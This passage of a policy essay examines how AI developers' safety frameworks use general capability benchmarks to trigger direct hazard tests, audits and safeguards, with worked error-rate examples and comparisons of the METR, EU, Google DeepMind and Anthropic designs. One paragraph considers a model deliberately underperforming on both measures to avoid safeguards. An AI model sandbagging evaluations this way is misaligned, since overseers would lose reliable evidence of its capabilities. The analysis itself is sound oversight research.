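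A rule against withdrawing results would prevent companies from choosing the best or worst of many runs. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. If the results serve as safety triggers, a company could give an auditor a complete record of its runs, including the settings. Forlini quotes Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI, who wants companies to explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a published score.

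Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when it became available inside the company, so that release delays don't hide acceleration. The rule must use the same kind of date for both models. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview only 19 days after it released Opus 4.6. Measuring from that release to that first use would turn the nine-point gain into a rate of 173 points a year, more than ten times the baseline.

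The rule must also define the internal date precisely. Anterola and colleagues mention both internal availability and the completion of training, but a company may use early versions for weeks before it finishes training. First internal use is the safer choice because the model can start to speed up research then. The company would then have to score that early version, since the final one might be more capable.

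Outsiders can't see internal dates, discarded test runs or individual survey answers, so most of these remedies depend on audits. An auditor would need access while the company was still using the model privately, because an audit after release would come too late to reveal a delay. Few companies promise anything close to this. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks and gave seven of them zero on the criterion of involving internal auditors. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a record of changes explaining why.

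California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A trigger that fixed the benchmarks, settings and dates in advance would make a violation much easier to prove. The fine is small for a company that builds frontier models, so an auditor's freedom to publish its findings might be a stronger deterrent.

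## Combining general measures with direct tests

Several frameworks already use general measures to decide when to run direct tests, which take more time and resources. *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* explains part of the appeal: finding out the most a model could do used to take little computing power or time, but it no longer does. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with an older model's within days. Testing for a specific dangerous skill can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

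### Designs in existing frameworks

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. A developer may skip the full tests only if its model scores below set thresholds on both general benchmarks and cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. The training-data condition would catch a small biology model that general benchmarks miss. Once a model fails any of these conditions, the developer runs the full tests and repeats them after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months.

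METR left the thresholds blank for developers to fill in, but suggested setting those for general benchmarks conservatively below the best scores of early 2024. Exceeding any one threshold is enough to start the full tests, so using more benchmarks tends to produce more false alarms. The template names eight benchmarks as examples. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly putting a harmless model over its threshold, and the errors were independent, about 34% of harmless models (1 − 0.95^8) would go to full tests. METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities and prefers to err on the side of safety.

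The EU's code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. A developer may define these by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, and must justify its choice. Worrying results can lead to an earlier full assessment, but the developer must complete one before release whatever the lighter evaluations show.

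The code sets no numbers for the trigger points, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests that a developer run the lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each stage of fine-tuning, and before it gives a model new tools or lets new teams use it. A model could qualify for less testing of a particular hazard if it scored no higher than a safe older model on benchmarks relevant to that hazard, created no new risk scenario, and had no other known change that might raise the risk. These conditions are stricter than only requiring the new model to be weaker overall.

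Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a frontier model outside the company, except in low-risk cases such as a release to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff first look at general benchmark scores and features such as size. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and they believe the gain could undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The company also sets "alert thresholds", based mainly on direct tests and expert opinion, to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment.

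Anthropic promises an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It makes a similar promise for models it uses only internally, if their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. That analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that a model qualifies, however long staff have been using it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. If it had decided two weeks into that period that the model qualified, the analysis would have been due two days after the announcement.

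| Design | What leads to more testing or analysis | Numbers set | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template | Any high score, or special training on chemical or biological data | 4x effective compute or six months, once full tests begin | The benchmark marks |
| EU code | Trigger points chosen by the developer | None for trigger points | When to test, and when to go deeper |
| METR's example framework | Growth in compute, new access or new abilities | 2x effective compute | Whether a change is material |
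| Google DeepMind | A gain that could undermine an earlier risk judgement | None | The size and importance of the gain |
| Anthropic | A significantly more capable or riskier model | 30 days for internal models | What counts as significant |

METR's comparison of company policies found that xAI and Magic, unlike most developers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, and that Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, sees an advantage in the EU code's requirement to define measurable risk tiers in advance, because a company then can't change how much risk it accepts just before a release. A company that has promised only to respond to "significant" gains can still make that change.

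### False alarms and missed hazards

Suppose that one model in five crosses a hazard threshold. A general measure raises an alarm for 80% of the models that cross it, and for 30% of those that don't. Out of 100 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the hazard threshold | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Does not cross it | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

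If the developer uses the measure to decide which models get full tests, it tests 40 of the 100 models and misses four of the 20 that crossed the threshold. Tests at fixed intervals would give it a later chance to find those four. If the measure replaces direct tests, the developer applies safeguards to the same 40 models, including 24 that don't need them. The four missed models go without safeguards, with no later test to find them.

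Only 16 of the 40 alarms are for hazardous models, so most are false. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a model is hazardous from 20% to about 7%. If only one model in 50 crossed the threshold, about 5% of alarms would be correct, even though the measure was no worse. A measure that works well for a common hazard can therefore be a poor basis for safeguards against a rare one.

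### Three decision rules

Direct tests make mistakes too, and they are often inconclusive. Suppose a full test gives the right answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer 10% of the time and no clear answer 30% of the time, and that its errors are independent of the general measure's. A company could then use one of three rules:

- **Either signal.** It adds safeguards after a general alarm or a positive direct test, so it has to test every model without an alarm.
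- **Both signals.** It adds safeguards only if an alarm is followed by a positive test.
- **Burden of proof.** It adds safeguards after an alarm unless a direct test clearly shows that the model is safe.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 of them hazardous, the rules would give these results:

| Rule | Full tests | Hazardous models without safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General measure alone | 0 | 40 | 240 |
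| Either signal | 600 | 16 | 296 |
| Both signals | 400 | 104 | 24 |
| Burden of proof | 400 | 56 | 96 |

Requiring both signals leaves more than half of the hazardous models without safeguards, mainly because the company treats an inconclusive test as reassuring. Shifting the burden of proof changes only that assumption, so that an inconclusive test becomes a reason to apply safeguards. This protects against 48 more hazardous models but adds 72 needless sets of safeguards, or 1.5 for each additional hazardous model covered. Acting on either signal protects against another 40 hazardous models, but it adds five needless sets for each one and requires 200 more full tests.

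The right rule therefore depends on the action it triggers. Acting on either signal makes sense for precautions with little downside, such as closer monitoring or better protection against theft. Shifting the burden of proof suits filters that could block legitimate biologists. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may prefer to include too many models in further testing, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. That argument is weaker for safeguards, because unnecessary safeguards also burden the model's users.

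The general measure and the direct test may also miss the same hazardous models, since a model could deliberately underperform on both. If the direct test missed every hazardous model that the general measure missed, applying safeguards whenever either one flagged a model would still leave 40 hazardous models without safeguards, the same number as with the general measure alone.

Existing frameworks use all three rules. Under METR's template, any one signal triggers full tests. Google DeepMind fully reassesses a later version only when there is both a material gain and a reason to doubt its earlier judgement. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration also requires both a doubled rate of progress and a plausible link to automation.

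Under METR's example framework, a new model would count as dangerous for biological weapons if its scores on biological benchmarks were similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless evidence such as a laboratory trial showed otherwise. The developers of those three models, all from 2025, had added safeguards as a precaution. A company could apply the same rule to a general score, but it would have to decide in advance how strong the contrary evidence must be. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI but couldn't rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success, so a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether it was enough. The rule might require, for example, that the upper end of a trial's interval for the increase be below 1.5-fold.

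### Safety margins and recalibration

The EU code requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that don't show its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. For a general measure, most of the margin covers the time a company needs to respond.

Suppose a company expects a hazard at 170 points on the public capability index, which rises by 14 points a year. It checks its models every two months, and needs two months to run full tests and three to build safeguards. The index rises about 8 points in those seven months. Adding 3.5 points for error in the score gives a margin of about 12 points, so the trigger should be at 158. If growth doubled to 28 points a year, the company would need a margin of about 20 points and a trigger at 150. This calculation leaves out uncertainty about where the hazard begins, which could be larger than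 everything else in the margin.

A company should therefore recalculate its triggers whenever the pace of progress changes. Google DeepMind says it may adjust its alert thresholds or test more often if progress erodes its safety buffer. The EU code requires developers to review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. In the example, the index would rise 14 points between annual reviews, more than the whole margin.

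Lowering the trigger can't make up for a weak measure. If the scores of hazardous and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the trigger enough to catch 95% of hazardous models instead of 80% would raise the false-alarm rate from 30% to 61%. Two-thirds of all models would then go to full tests. Catching 99% would send 86% of all models to full tests, so the company might as well test every model.

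If a direct test finds a hazard in a model below the trigger, the company should lower the trigger at once, but it should be slower to raise the trigger after false alarms. Google DeepMind may raise an alert threshold if it finds that a model is still far from the dangerous level and its risks remain acceptable. But in the example, where 60% of alarms are false, four alarms in a row would all be false 13% of the time even if nothing was wrong with the trigger.

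A company that tests only after an alarm can't learn how many hazards it misses, so it also needs to test some models that didn't trigger an alarm. In the example, about one in 15 of those models is hazardous. A company with six such models a year would have to test all of them for two and a half years, on average, to find a hazardous one. Companies would learn much faster if they pooled their results.

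Sometimes the hazard threshold itself is set at the wrong level. In August 2025, METR's example framework defined a risk tier for automated research that a model would reach if it could complete eight-hour machine-learning projects with a 50% success rate, or more than double researchers' speed. Six months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on its software tasks exceeded eight hours, yet METR still judged the model's risk to be very low. The two sets of tasks differ, but the eight-hour threshold was probably too low. Under the EU code, a company that changed such a tier would have to record how and why in a changelog, which makes it harder to quietly raise a threshold because a model has reached it.

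### When no valid direct test exists

The case for relying entirely on a general measure is strongest where direct tests have stopped working, as Anthropic's automated tests of AI research have. If a test can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, waiting for its result only delays the safeguards. A general measure at least gives a company something to commit to in advance. Similarly, the EU code says that developers identifying risks should consider trends in research and adoption where the data don't allow a complete assessment.

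The main objection is that a company without a valid direct test can't know how good its general measure is. The 80% and 30% in the example would have to come from comparing alarms with actual hazards. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether the trigger would go off early enough. A company might also stop paying for better tests once the general measure satisfied its framework.

These objections rule out using a low score to remove safeguards, but they are much weaker against using a high score to add them. Without a valid direct test, I would use the general measure only to add safeguards, starting with those that do the least harm if the alarm is false, such as stronger security and closer monitoring. The arrangement should have an end date, so that the company has to renew it publicly or replace it with a direct test. The lack of a direct test matters less when the hazard is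 rapid progress itself, because the general measure tracks that directly.

### Whether publishing the measures restrains anyone

Some people who work on AI safety doubt that measuring general capabilities reduces risk. They argue that a chart of rapid progress is more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public, who can already try the models. In January 2026, for example, the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's work and called AI agents' performance on long tasks the exponential curve to bet on. A published trend can also become a target. Gordon Moore, who predicted the steady growth of computing power on chips, later called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace.

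The criticism is fair for a chart with no obligations attached. Competitors probably learn little from such a chart, since they can test each other's public models. Investors may well learn something, though nobody has measured how much money these charts have attracted. Governments have fewer ways to track AI progress themselves. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that following the frontier was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office, and recommended a technical foresight unit. Published measures would help such a unit, but would be of little use to a regulator with no staff to read them.

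A trigger addresses the criticism more directly than a chart does because it commits a company to act when a model reaches a given score. It also requires less disclosure. A company could publish the trigger in advance, announce when a model crosses it, and give the exact scores of unreleased models only to an auditor. Rivals would still learn that the company had a strong model, but they would also see what it had promised to do next.
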